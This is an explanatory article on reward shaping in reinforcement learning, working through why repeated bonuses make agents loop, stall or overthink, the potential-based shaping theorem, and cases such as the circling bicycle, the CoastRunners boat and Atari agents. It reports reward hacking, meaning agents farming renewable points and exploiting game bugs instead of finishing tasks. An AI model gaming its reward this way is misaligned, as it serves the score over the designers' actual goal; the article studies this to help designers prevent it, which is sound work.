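# Per-occurrence behaviour bonuses that make agents loop, stall or overthink

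## Why paying for each occurrence can make finishing a bad choice

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, and a program scores what happens with numbers called rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. Training shifts its behaviour toward whatever has brought in more reward. Designers often add rewards for behaviour they think helps the agent reach a goal. For example, a simulated robot may get a small reward for every step in the right direction, and a language model may get one every time it checks its own work. A per-occurrence bonus is a reward of this kind that the agent gets each time the behaviour occurs, however often it has occurred before.

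Designers usually add per-occurrence bonuses to speed up training or instil a habit. Since the late 1990s, these bonuses have also produced agents that loop, delay finishing a task, or keep working on a problem they have already solved. Much of this happens because repeated bonuses can add up to more reward than finishing, as a task with just two actions can show.

### One task with two actions

Suppose an agent has written down an answer to a problem and can either check it or submit it. Checking earns a bonus b and leaves the agent with the same answer and the same two options. Submitting earns a reward R and ends the attempt. Assume for now that the answer is correct and that further checks are useless.

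An episode is one attempt, from its start to the submission or a time limit. The return is the total reward over an episode. Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth 9.9 if it comes one step later and about 3.7 if it comes a hundred steps later. Discounting keeps the return finite when an episode could go on forever. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

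A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "submit at once", "check three times, then submit" or "check forever". The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return under the rewards as written, whatever the designer intended. A badly designed reward can therefore make behaviour mathematically optimal but wrong in practice, as Bista warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

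The reward R is an outcome reward, given once, at the end, for the result. The bonus b is a shaping reward, added to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The term "shaping" comes from the training of animals and children. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. A dog acting at random may never bring them, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Once the dog has learned to go into the closet, the trainer stops rewarding it for that step. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. A programmer typically writes the bonus once and leaves it in place, and small bonuses can then add up until they outweigh the reward for the goal.

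### The threshold

If the agent submits now, it gets R. If it checks once more and then submits, it gets b + γR: the bonus at once, and the outcome reward one step late. Checking is the better choice whenever

b > (1 − γ)R.

The right-hand side is what the agent loses by receiving R one step later. With R = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.1. A bonus of 0.2 is twice that loss, so the agent gains by delaying one step to collect it, even though a designer could easily think the bonus is too small to matter because it is only one-fiftieth of the reward for finishing.

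A check leaves the agent exactly where it was, so if one check is worth making, the next is too. There is no sensible stopping point in between. The return for n checks followed by a submission is

R + (1 − γⁿ) × (b/(1 − γ) − R),

where b/(1 − γ) is the value of checking for ever. If that value is greater than R, every further check raises the return. If it is smaller, every further check lowers it. For R = 10 the numbers come out as follows.

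| Checks before submitting | b = 0.2, γ = 0.99 | b = 0.05, γ = 0.99 | b = 0.05, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.10 | 9.95 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 10.96 | 9.52 | 10.50 |
| 100 | 16.34 | 6.83 | 15.00 |
| never submits | 20.00 | 5.00 | grows without limit |

With the larger bonus, endless checking is worth 20, twice as much as a correct answer. With the smaller bonus, it is worth 5, and the agent does best by submitting at once.

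The last column shows the case without discounting. Delay doesn't reduce the value of later rewards, so the threshold falls to zero and any positive bonus is enough to favour another check. No number of checks is optimal, because one more always adds b.

A time limit makes the return finite, but the agent can still gain by delaying. Suppose it has 100 actions, earns 0.05 for each check and 10 for submitting, and does not discount future rewards. Its best plan is to check 99 times and submit with its last action, for a return of 14.95. Submitting immediately would bring 10, and checking until the limit would bring only 5. Waiting until the last action to submit works only if the agent knows how much time it has left. Without access to a clock, it cannot reliably tell when to submit and may run out of time first.

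### What discounting does without a bonus

With b = 0 in the same model, only the discount favours finishing quickly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the only reward is a verdict of right or wrong at the end, and γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the optimal policy is the shortest successful one. In the checking task, that means submitting at once. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that where success ends the episode, discounting gives earlier success a higher value, and setting γ = 1 removes that advantage. An undiscounted agent with no bonus gets 10 whether it submits now or after fifty useless checks, so even the smallest bonus per check makes delay the better choice.

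Discounting does not always prevent looping, though. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a task with only costs and no bonus, in which the optimal policy can still be a loop. The path to the goal has five steps, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while going round a cycle costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the path is better because it costs 15 in total, while the cycle's total cost is infinite. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the path costs about 11.4 and the cycle only 10, because discounting shrinks distant costs to almost nothing. At 0.95 the path is better again, at 13.1 against 20 for the cycle. So a lower γ reduces the incentive to keep collecting a repeated bonus, but it can also make an agent put off an expensive finish indefinitely.

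### What the condition depends on

The trap requires a bonus that the agent can earn repeatedly. If only the first check earned a bonus, the agent would gain b once and then have no reason to stay. Submitting must also end the bonuses. If it gave the agent a single reward equal to all the bonuses still to come, the agent would gain nothing by waiting. Finally, the agent must lose little reward by continuing. A penalty on each check, for instance, would directly offset the bonus.

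The threshold also depends on how likely the answer is to be correct. If the agent is right with probability p, submitting is worth pR on average, and the threshold drops to (1 − γ)pR. The bonus of 0.05 was harmless when the answer was certain to be correct. If the agent has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, the same bonus is too large, because submitting is worth 3 on average and endless checking is still worth 5. A bonus tested on easy problems may therefore fail on hard ones.

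Checking can be worthwhile without a bonus. If one more check raised the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 90 per cent, the value of submitting would rise from 8 to 8.91 even after the delay, so the agent would have good reason to check. Once the answer has stopped improving, only the bonus gives the agent a reason to keep checking.

### Looping, stalling and padding

The same incentive can show itself in different ways, depending on what limits the episode and the payments.

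An agent that loops never finishes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyses a small grid world where an agent must get around an obstacle to reach a goal. One bonus rewards every move that shortens the straight-line distance to the goal but doesn't penalise moves that lengthen it, so the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping away and then forward again. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions per round, including turns, and yields about 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, this loop has a return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

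Stalling means that the agent finishes as late as it can, or lets the time run out because continuing pays more than ending. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, work out such a case for a language model that gathers evidence from a series of images before it answers. Their task breaks down into subgoals, of which the answer is one, and a verifier tracks the share completed so far. One possible reward pays out that whole share at every step. Take five equally weighted subgoals and a budget of 32 actions. An agent that quickly secures the other four and then sits on them, never answering, collects 0.8 at each step, or 25.6 in all. An agent that makes steady progress and completes the task on the last step collects 16.5. The gap widens in proportion to the length of the episode. (Where an answer ends the episode, sitting on the evidence and answering at the very last step would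 pay slightly more still, just as in the checking task with a time limit.)

Padding means that the agent finishes in reasonable time but takes useless extra steps. It naturally results when the bonuses stop before the episode ends. If the first three checks earn 0.2 each and later ones earn nothing, the optimal policy is to make three checks and submit. In a system that reasons in words, padding takes the form of overthinking, reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Padding is the mildest of these failures and probably the hardest to notice, because the agent still completes the task.

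### The policy that training finds

The discussion so far concerns the optimal policy, but training does not compute that policy. The agent starts with some behaviour and tries variations, and training reinforces whatever has earned reward. This creates a tension between exploration and exploitation, because an agent that always does what currently looks best may never find anything better.

In the checking task, an agent can fail to learn the optimal behaviour whether that is checking forever or submitting. With a bonus of 0.2, endless checking is worth 20, but an agent that starts out submitting almost every time will mostly see the effect of a single extra check, which raises its return from 10 to 10.1. If the rewards are noisy, it may not notice the difference for a long time. With a bonus of 0.05, submitting is optimal, but if it requires a long sequence of actions that the agent has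 not yet found, the only reward the agent has seen is the bonus. It may then settle into a loop worth 5 when 10 was available.

The reward encouraged only some of the loops in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. They trained agents on two versions of the grid, one with a wall and one with a strip of lava, each with a single opening, and gave them 324 steps per episode. With the bonus for every approaching move, all 20 runs failed to learn the task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every test episode. Shuttling between two squares for a full episode would have earned about 6.4 in bonuses, but the agents collected 11.0 to 11.5, so they had evidently found circuits that earned more, perhaps longer straight runs with fewer turns. The researchers also supplied the distance information through potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that cannot accumulate round a loop and leaves the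 optimal policy unchanged. All ten runs then learned the version with the wall and seven of ten learned the version with lava, so the distance information itself was not the cause of the failures.

The other loops are harder to explain. In one condition the agents saw only a five-by-five patch of the grid, and the potential-based bonus tracked the true walking distance to the goal. Three of ten runs there got stuck in loops and never learned, although looping was not optimal. In those runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal (2.51 to 2.77 against 2.11 to 2.14). That might have explained the loops, but when the researchers shifted the bonus so that standing still was penalised, two of ten runs still failed. None failed without a bonus. The researchers leave the cause open, and ten runs per condition is a small sample. Agents with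 no bonus also looped in the lava world. When they always took their most probable action, they ran out of time in 38 per cent of test episodes, going round in circles each time, because they had not found the opening. An agent's looping therefore does not prove that its reward makes looping the best policy.

A reward that favours stalling does not always produce an agent that stalls. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for held evidence at every step. It fully completed 22.6 per cent of 500 test tasks, against 25.8 per cent for a model rewarded only for changes in progress and 23.8 per cent for one with no progress reward. The repeated reward did some damage, but the model came nowhere close to never answering. Two features of the training probably help explain this. The model first learned from examples of completed tasks, and a penalty kept it from drifting far from what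 it had learned there. The method also weighted each action by its immediate reward, not by everything that followed, so training did not directly maximise the accumulated reward that makes stalling optimal.

Designers therefore have to check what the agent does as well as the formula. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test reward functions written by a language model. If the average reward in a short trial run is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes, their program flags that the agent may be collecting the bonus without completing the task. They call this rule a heuristic and not a proof, which seems right, because it can catch an agent that loops but would miss one that pads its work and still succeeds.

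### When a bonus does no harm

A repeated bonus can be harmless if it is small enough. In the checking task with discounting, submitting immediately remains optimal for any bonus below (1 − γ)R, where R is the reward the agent can actually expect from submitting. This limit shrinks as γ approaches 1. For R = 10, it is 1 at γ = 0.9, 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

If a cap limits the total bonus for checks to 2 per episode, an agent that never submits earns at most 2, while submitting a correct answer still earns 10, with or without discounting. *ELLA* (2021), which gives agents bonuses for completing low-level instructions on the way to a larger task, caps the bonus for each instruction in each episode with the stated aim of preventing cycles. It also sets the size of the bonus so that no failed attempt earns more than an optimal one. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus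 does not accumulate but may still change which course of action is best. With γ = 0.99, a single bonus of 0.2 for the first check raises the return from 10 to 10.1, so the optimal agent makes one pointless check before it submits.

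## The bicycle that rode in circles and the reward rule that followed

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known loop of this kind. They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their first bonus for riding toward the goal made the agent ride in circles near the start. A year later, three other researchers worked out which bonuses avoid this failure in any task.

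### Learning to balance, then to steer

The agent's first task was to keep the bicycle balanced, as Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The bicycle was a computer model of a real one, simplified only by making the front fork vertical, which made the equations easier to derive but the task harder for the agent. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and could shift its weight to one side, as cyclists do in a bend. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

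A penalty at the moment of the fall gives little information about which earlier action caused it. The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), therefore adjusts its estimates for several of the preceding actions. It keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next action. Each choice also leaves a trace that shrinks exponentially, and λ (lambda) controls how quickly. When a penalty arrives, the estimates for the choices with the strongest traces change the most.

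In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Training stopped once an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average across 40 agents.

Riding to a goal is harder, because the agent must stay upright and find the right direction at the same time. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because their reward function favoured this behaviour.

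Suppose the bonus is proportional to the metres gained towards the goal, there is no penalty for moving away, and the goal is far off. On each lap of a circle, the bicycle spends half the ride getting closer to the goal and earns a bonus for the circle's full diameter. A circle with a radius of 20 metres therefore earns 40 metres' worth of bonus per lap of about 126 metres. That is roughly a third as much per metre as riding straight to the goal, and the ratio is the same for other radii. But the agent can keep collecting the bonus indefinitely by circling, because it never reaches the goal. Leaving aside discounting and the reward for arriving, circling has earned more than the straight ride once the bicycle has covered a little over three times the initial distance to the goal.

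Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined problem of balancing and then driving to a goal. They tried to keep the extra signals separate from the base task, and they describe their reinforcement function as "independent of the task the agent tries to learn to solve". That aim is sensible, but another designer can't use it to work out which extra rewards will leave the right behaviour optimal.

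The bicycle example is usually told alongside a story about robot soccer. David Andre and Astro Teller reportedly rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, and the agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. The story comes without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example, but the mechanism is the same. Touching the ball is useful because it gives the player possession, but the agent was rewarded for every touch, regardless of how much it helped with possession.

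### One loop in numbers

Imagine an agent that starts 10 metres from a goal and moves one metre at a time. It gets a bonus of 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and 0 for each metre it moves away. Each forward-and-back loop earns 1, so ten loops earn as much bonus as the trip to the goal, and eleven earn more.

Now suppose moving back earns −1. The loop then earns 1 − 1 = 0, however many times the agent repeats it. The trip to the goal still earns 10, so the agent still gets a signal at every step about which way to go.

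A flat penalty on every move prevents looping only if it is large enough. Klassen gives an example in which a bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 for every move and earning 100 for reaching the goal. A bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. If each step back also subtracts 3, a round trip has a net loss of 2, the same as without the bonus.

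The same fix works for the soccer bonus. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for gaining possession and −1 for losing it, it earns nothing extra by repeatedly releasing the ball and touching it again.

### Paying for a change in score

The general form of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who set out to explain some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping. They attach a score, which they call a potential and write as Φ (phi), to every state, where a state is a full description of the agent's situation. The score can be any function of the state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s', it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

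F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The action appears only on the left because the bonus depends only on where the move starts and ends. In the example with distances, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step from 10 to 9 then gives a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1, and the step back gives −10 + 9 = −1.

The theorem states that adding such an F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it, and the other way round. Klassen gives a proof through the equations that define optimal values, but simply adding up the payments is enough. Over the first three steps of an episode, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted bonuses are

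[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the two in Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle folds away. After N steps, the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero over an endless episode. The return with the bonus is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀), the score of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Randomness doesn't change this, because the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) for every possible sequence of events and so also on average. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still best, the others keep their ranking, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

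The γ in the formula makes the terms cancel, so looping forever earns the same discounted bonus as going straight to the goal. Take γ = 0.99 and let Φ again be minus the distance. A step from 10 to 9 now earns 1.09 and the step back earns −0.9, so one loop earns about 0.2 after discounting. Repeated forever, the loops earn a discounted total of 10. An agent that goes straight to the goal also earns 10, as does one that stands still forever at a distance of 10, earning 0.1 per step. Only the task's own reward distinguishes them. Their undiscounted totals differ, which may be why timed-out episodes in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world could show more undiscounted reward than successful ones.

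The theorem allows any score Φ, but some choices help the agent more than others. The ideal score would be the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. Designers don't know these values before training, so they approximate them. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. The score is minus a rough estimate of the moves remaining, calculated as the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raises the score by a fifth of the estimated length of the task. Because the state records which flags the agent has, the agent can collect that rise only once per flag. The Delta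 rule for scoring the reasoning steps of language models, discussed later, also rewards differences between scores.

### What the theorem says about other bonuses

The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The one exception is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't change which policy is optimal. So for any bonus that doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some task whose optimal policy it spoils, though it may leave many other tasks unharmed.

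The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a bonus is not a difference of scores, two routes between the same two states must collect different total bonuses, say 5 on the first and 2 on the second. In a task whose own rewards make the second route better by 1, adding the bonus makes the first better by 2, so the agent takes the wrong one. No such task could exist if all routes between the same two states collected equal bonuses, but the bonus would then be a difference of scores, because each state's score could be defined as the total bonus collected on the way there from a fixed starting state.

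In the earlier checking task, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 per check was harmless when the answer was certain to be correct but too large when it had only a 30 per cent chance of being correct. The potential-based version of this bonus would be safe in both cases because it would also add a reward of 5 at submission, which is exactly what the agent gives up by no longer checking.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows the task can therefore use bonuses that the 1999 rule excludes. Potential-based bonuses don't require that knowledge. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, without assumptions about a task's rewards and how actions change its states, only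 bonuses equivalent to potential-based ones are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Since designers add shaping to tasks they can't solve by hand, that seems a strong reason to start with potential-based bonuses.

### The score must be zero when the episode ends

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes in the proof because the episode runs forever. Most training episodes end, so the term remains. Unlike Φ(s₀), it depends on the agent's actions, which determine the state where the episode ends.

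Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a choice between two final states to show that a potential-based bonus can change the optimal policy. The first state has a reward of 0 and a score of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a score of 10. The agent is in a state with a score of 0. With the bonus, entering the first state gives a total reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first state, although its reward without the bonus is 0.

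Grześ had earlier proposed making the last bonus of the episode zero. He found this doesn't solve the problem, because the same difference in scores can occur one step earlier, in the states just before the end. He instead sets the score of the final state to zero. The last bonus is then −Φ of the state before it, which cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising scores since the start. If the score fell along the way, the last bonus makes up the loss.

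In Klassen's row of positions, the goal's score of 9 is a harmless exception because every episode ends there and nothing is discounted, so every policy gains the same 9. This no longer holds once an episode can end in more than one place.

Time limits create many final states that are easy to overlook, because the designer may not think of a state as final when time runs out there. Suppose a task has no discounting, the score rises from 0 at the start to 9 just before the goal, and reaching the goal earns 5. The designer sets the goal's score to zero but leaves the other scores unchanged when time runs out. An agent that reaches the goal collects 9 on the way, loses 9 at the last step and earns 5, for a total of 5. An agent that stops just short of the goal and waits for the time limit keeps its 9, so stalling is the optimal policy even though the designer used the right formula.

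If the score also counts as zero when time runs out, the waiting agent ends with 0 and finishing is better again. Grześ's condition applies only to the state where an episode stops. The same state keeps its ordinary score in any episode that continues past it.

### A safe bonus can still teach slowly

Even with the final score set to zero, the agent in the last example gets a reward of 5 − 9 = −4 for the step that reaches the goal. Finishing is still its best option, because every other ending also takes away the score it has built up. But an agent that hasn't tried the other endings hasn't learned this, so the negative reward can steer it away from the goal. The theorem guarantees which behaviour is optimal, but not that an agent will find it, or how quickly.

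*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (2011), by Wiewiora, helps explain why. It compares two agents that use an algorithm such as Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. One agent receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Wiewiora proves that if both agents go through the same experiences, they correct their estimates by the same amounts at every step. The bonus therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. This can save the agent a lot of searching if those estimates are good, but the agent has to unlearn them if they are bad.

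How much the bonus helps also depends on the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this with an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They used the ideal score, the true value of each state, so every optimal move gave a reward of exactly 0 and every other move gave less. Yet when all initial estimates were 1, or all were −1, the agent did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 1, every action it tried turned out worse than estimated, so it had to try them all, perhaps several times. With initial estimates of −1, a mediocre action could look better than all the untried ones, and the agent stuck with it. With initial estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly, but its performance took many more steps to become stable. Starting 0.01 away from 0 removed that problem.

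Müller and Kudenko also derive how large the scores can be before finishing starts to look bad, as it did in the example with −4. If the initial estimates are zero, each state's score should lie between the reward for an ordinary step and the reward for reaching the goal, so a score of 9 is too high for a goal worth 5. This range exists only if the task itself gives a larger reward for reaching the goal than for an ordinary step. If it doesn't, potential-based shaping can't supply a reason to finish.

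To correct badly matched estimates, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the score of every state except the final ones. This changes the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount. The final scores have to stay at zero, so the whole constant is subtracted from the reward when the episode ends. They warn that this can make an agent rush to end the episode in any final state, or avoid all final states, including the goal. They consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the agent reaches.

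An agent can also receive a positive reward for moving away from the goal. If the score is minus the distance and γ is 0.99, an agent 200 metres from the goal receives about 3 for a step of one metre forward and about 1 for a step of one metre back. An agent that has tried both can tell that the step forward has the larger reward, but one that has only ever stepped back may repeat that step because its reward was positive.

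Most of this evidence comes from small environments, but Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the rule on a larger problem in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot, controlling ten leg joints, to run at commanded speeds. They used three common shaping rewards, for an upright body, a body height near 0.6 metres and regular joint positions. In the direct version, the robot earned these rewards at every step for good posture. In the potential-based version, it earned only the change in them from one step to the next. A third version had no shaping rewards. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the baseline rewards alone, so the size of the shaping rewards could not affect the scores.

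The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, whereas earlier studies had reported large gains on simpler problems. But its results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards, which reduced the need for tuning. This is useful because engineers spend a lot of time on such weights, though the evidence comes from one robot and one kind of task.

The experiment also departed from the theorem. The researchers found that the discount in the formula made learning unstable, so they paid Φ(s') − Φ(s), while the training algorithm went on discounting at 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The size of the departure follows from rewriting the payment:

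Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is the safe bonus. The rest is a direct bonus, given at every step, equal to one per cent of the score of the state the robot has just reached. For a robot that is supposed to keep running, a small reward for good posture probably does little harm. But in a task with a finish, where the score is highest just before the goal, the same bonus would slightly reward the robot for staying there.

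## CoastRunners and other games in which agents farm points

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bonus that made their bicycle go in circles, but video games come with a score, which researchers often use as the reward when training agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and learned to stop racing. This is the best-known case of point farming, which means repeatedly collecting the same renewable reward instead of completing the task.

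### Three targets in a lagoon

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that players who scored highly would also finish the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

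The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. The post gives no raw scores, number of training runs or episode length, so it is hard to tell how robust the 20 per cent figure is.

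### A proxy or a shaping reward

Researchers describe the mistake in different ways. OpenAI described the score as a proxy, an imperfect but easily measured stand-in for what the researchers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls the points a shaping reward that "changed the optimal policy". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) similarly describes the points as rewarding a means of completing laps rather than the laps themselves.

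The diagnosis affects the repair because a designer can remove a shaping reward, or make it potential-based, and still have the task's own reward. But the boat had only the game's score. If the game gave no points for finishing and a designer had made the target points potential-based, then circling, racing and standing still would all have had the same return. For that repair to work, the designer would first have had to add a reward for finishing the race.

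OpenAI's description therefore seems better for this case. The targets came with the game, and nobody at OpenAI added them to speed up learning. Krakovna and colleagues are still right about the mechanism, since a boat hits targets on its way round the course, and the game rewarded hits without limit.

### What made circling worthwhile

The agent scored more by looping than by finishing the race because the targets reappeared, they apparently didn't lose value with each hit, and finishing didn't earn enough points to make up for those lost by leaving the lagoon. The following example of a race uses invented numbers to show how much each factor matters.

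An episode lasts at most 300 seconds. Driving the course takes 100 seconds and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each. Crossing the finish line earns another 50 points, for a total of 250, and ends the episode. A lagoon next to the start has three more targets, also worth 10 points each. Circling it takes 10 seconds, and the targets reappear before the next circle. The agent can circle any number of times before driving the course, but it can drive the course only once. Rewards are not discounted.

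| Rule (invented numbers) | Race at once | Circle 20 times, then race | Circle until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 250 | 850 | 900 |
| Lagoon targets don't reappear | 250 | 280 | 30 |
| Each hit halves a target's value | 250 | 310 | 60 |
| Finishing earns 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Finishing earns 1,200, minus 4 per second taken | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

Under the original rules, the agent earns 3 points per second in the lagoon and 2.5 by racing, so it never leaves the lagoon. If the targets don't reappear, it does best to circle once and then race. Further circles don't earn points or lose any.

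Halving a target's value with each hit limits the lagoon's total reward to 60 points. The best policy is now to finish, but only at the last moment, because each extra circle still adds a little reward and the agent has 200 seconds to spare. With a time penalty of 0.1 points per second, each circle incurs a 1-point penalty. The agent then leaves after five circles, because the sixth would earn only 0.94.

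A larger prize for finishing also makes the boat finish, but again only at the end of the episode. However large the prize, an agent that circles first gets it plus 600 points from the lagoon. To make the agent race at once, the prize has to shrink with time. In the last row, each circle earns 30 points and reduces the prize by 40, so racing at once is best. The prize must also start high enough. If it started at 1,000 instead of 1,200, racing at once would earn 800 points and the agent would go back to circling for 900.

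Marklund and colleagues show that an agent can fail to pursue even a valuable goal if it can reach that goal only rarely. In their model, an agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move on, which has a small probability of happening at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and starts again. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. If the goal is worth 20 and the chance of moving on is 1 in 50, going for the goal earns about 0.37 per step on average, while staying in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible result.

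If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 1 per step, while going for the goal earns only about 0.40. The best policy under the mistaken reward is then the worst under the true one, even though the goal is still worth twenty times as much as the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove the general result only for this small model, but they expect the same problem wherever valuable goals are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

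### Loops in Atari games

Agents have found similar loops in Atari 2600 games, which researchers have long used as a test bed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each play one episode, and averaged the best 50, giving more weight to those with higher scores. This method uses only each episode's total score, so it involves no discounting. Episodes lasted up to 25,000 steps and continued after the agent lost a life.

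In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could keep repeating the jump.

A second agent completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random, until the platforms began to blink and it gained close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues consider this a bug in the game. The agent couldn't trigger it reliably and scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes. The three longest training runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The bug almost certainly explains the first average, because eight episodes near a million points, averaged with 22 low ones, would produce it.

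In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the spot where enemies appear so it could kill them as they arrived. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ended. The three longest runs averaged between 4,581 and 5,879 points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists 7,128 for a human beginner and 251,916 for the world record, so farming enemies was not a particularly good way to score.

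Toromanoff and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on 61 Atari games, training on 200 million frames of each. Earlier studies had usually stopped episodes after 5 or 30 minutes of play, but this one let them run for up to 100 hours unless the agent went 5 minutes without any reward. That rule stops an agent that is stuck but not one that keeps scoring in a loop. In Bank Heist, the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, because bonuses reappear when it changes level. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

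The boat scored more by looping than it could have by finishing the race, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues call the Atari loops suboptimal. An agent found a small, steady source of points early on and spent the rest of training there. The record for Bank Heist is 82,058, so much better policies existed under the same scoring. The problem was at least partly poor exploration, which a new reward wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

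The training program also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agents weren't learning from the exact score the game displays. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which the program reduced to 1, so the agent did better by knocking down pins one at a time. The same clipping may have hidden the value of reaching the next level in Kangaroo.

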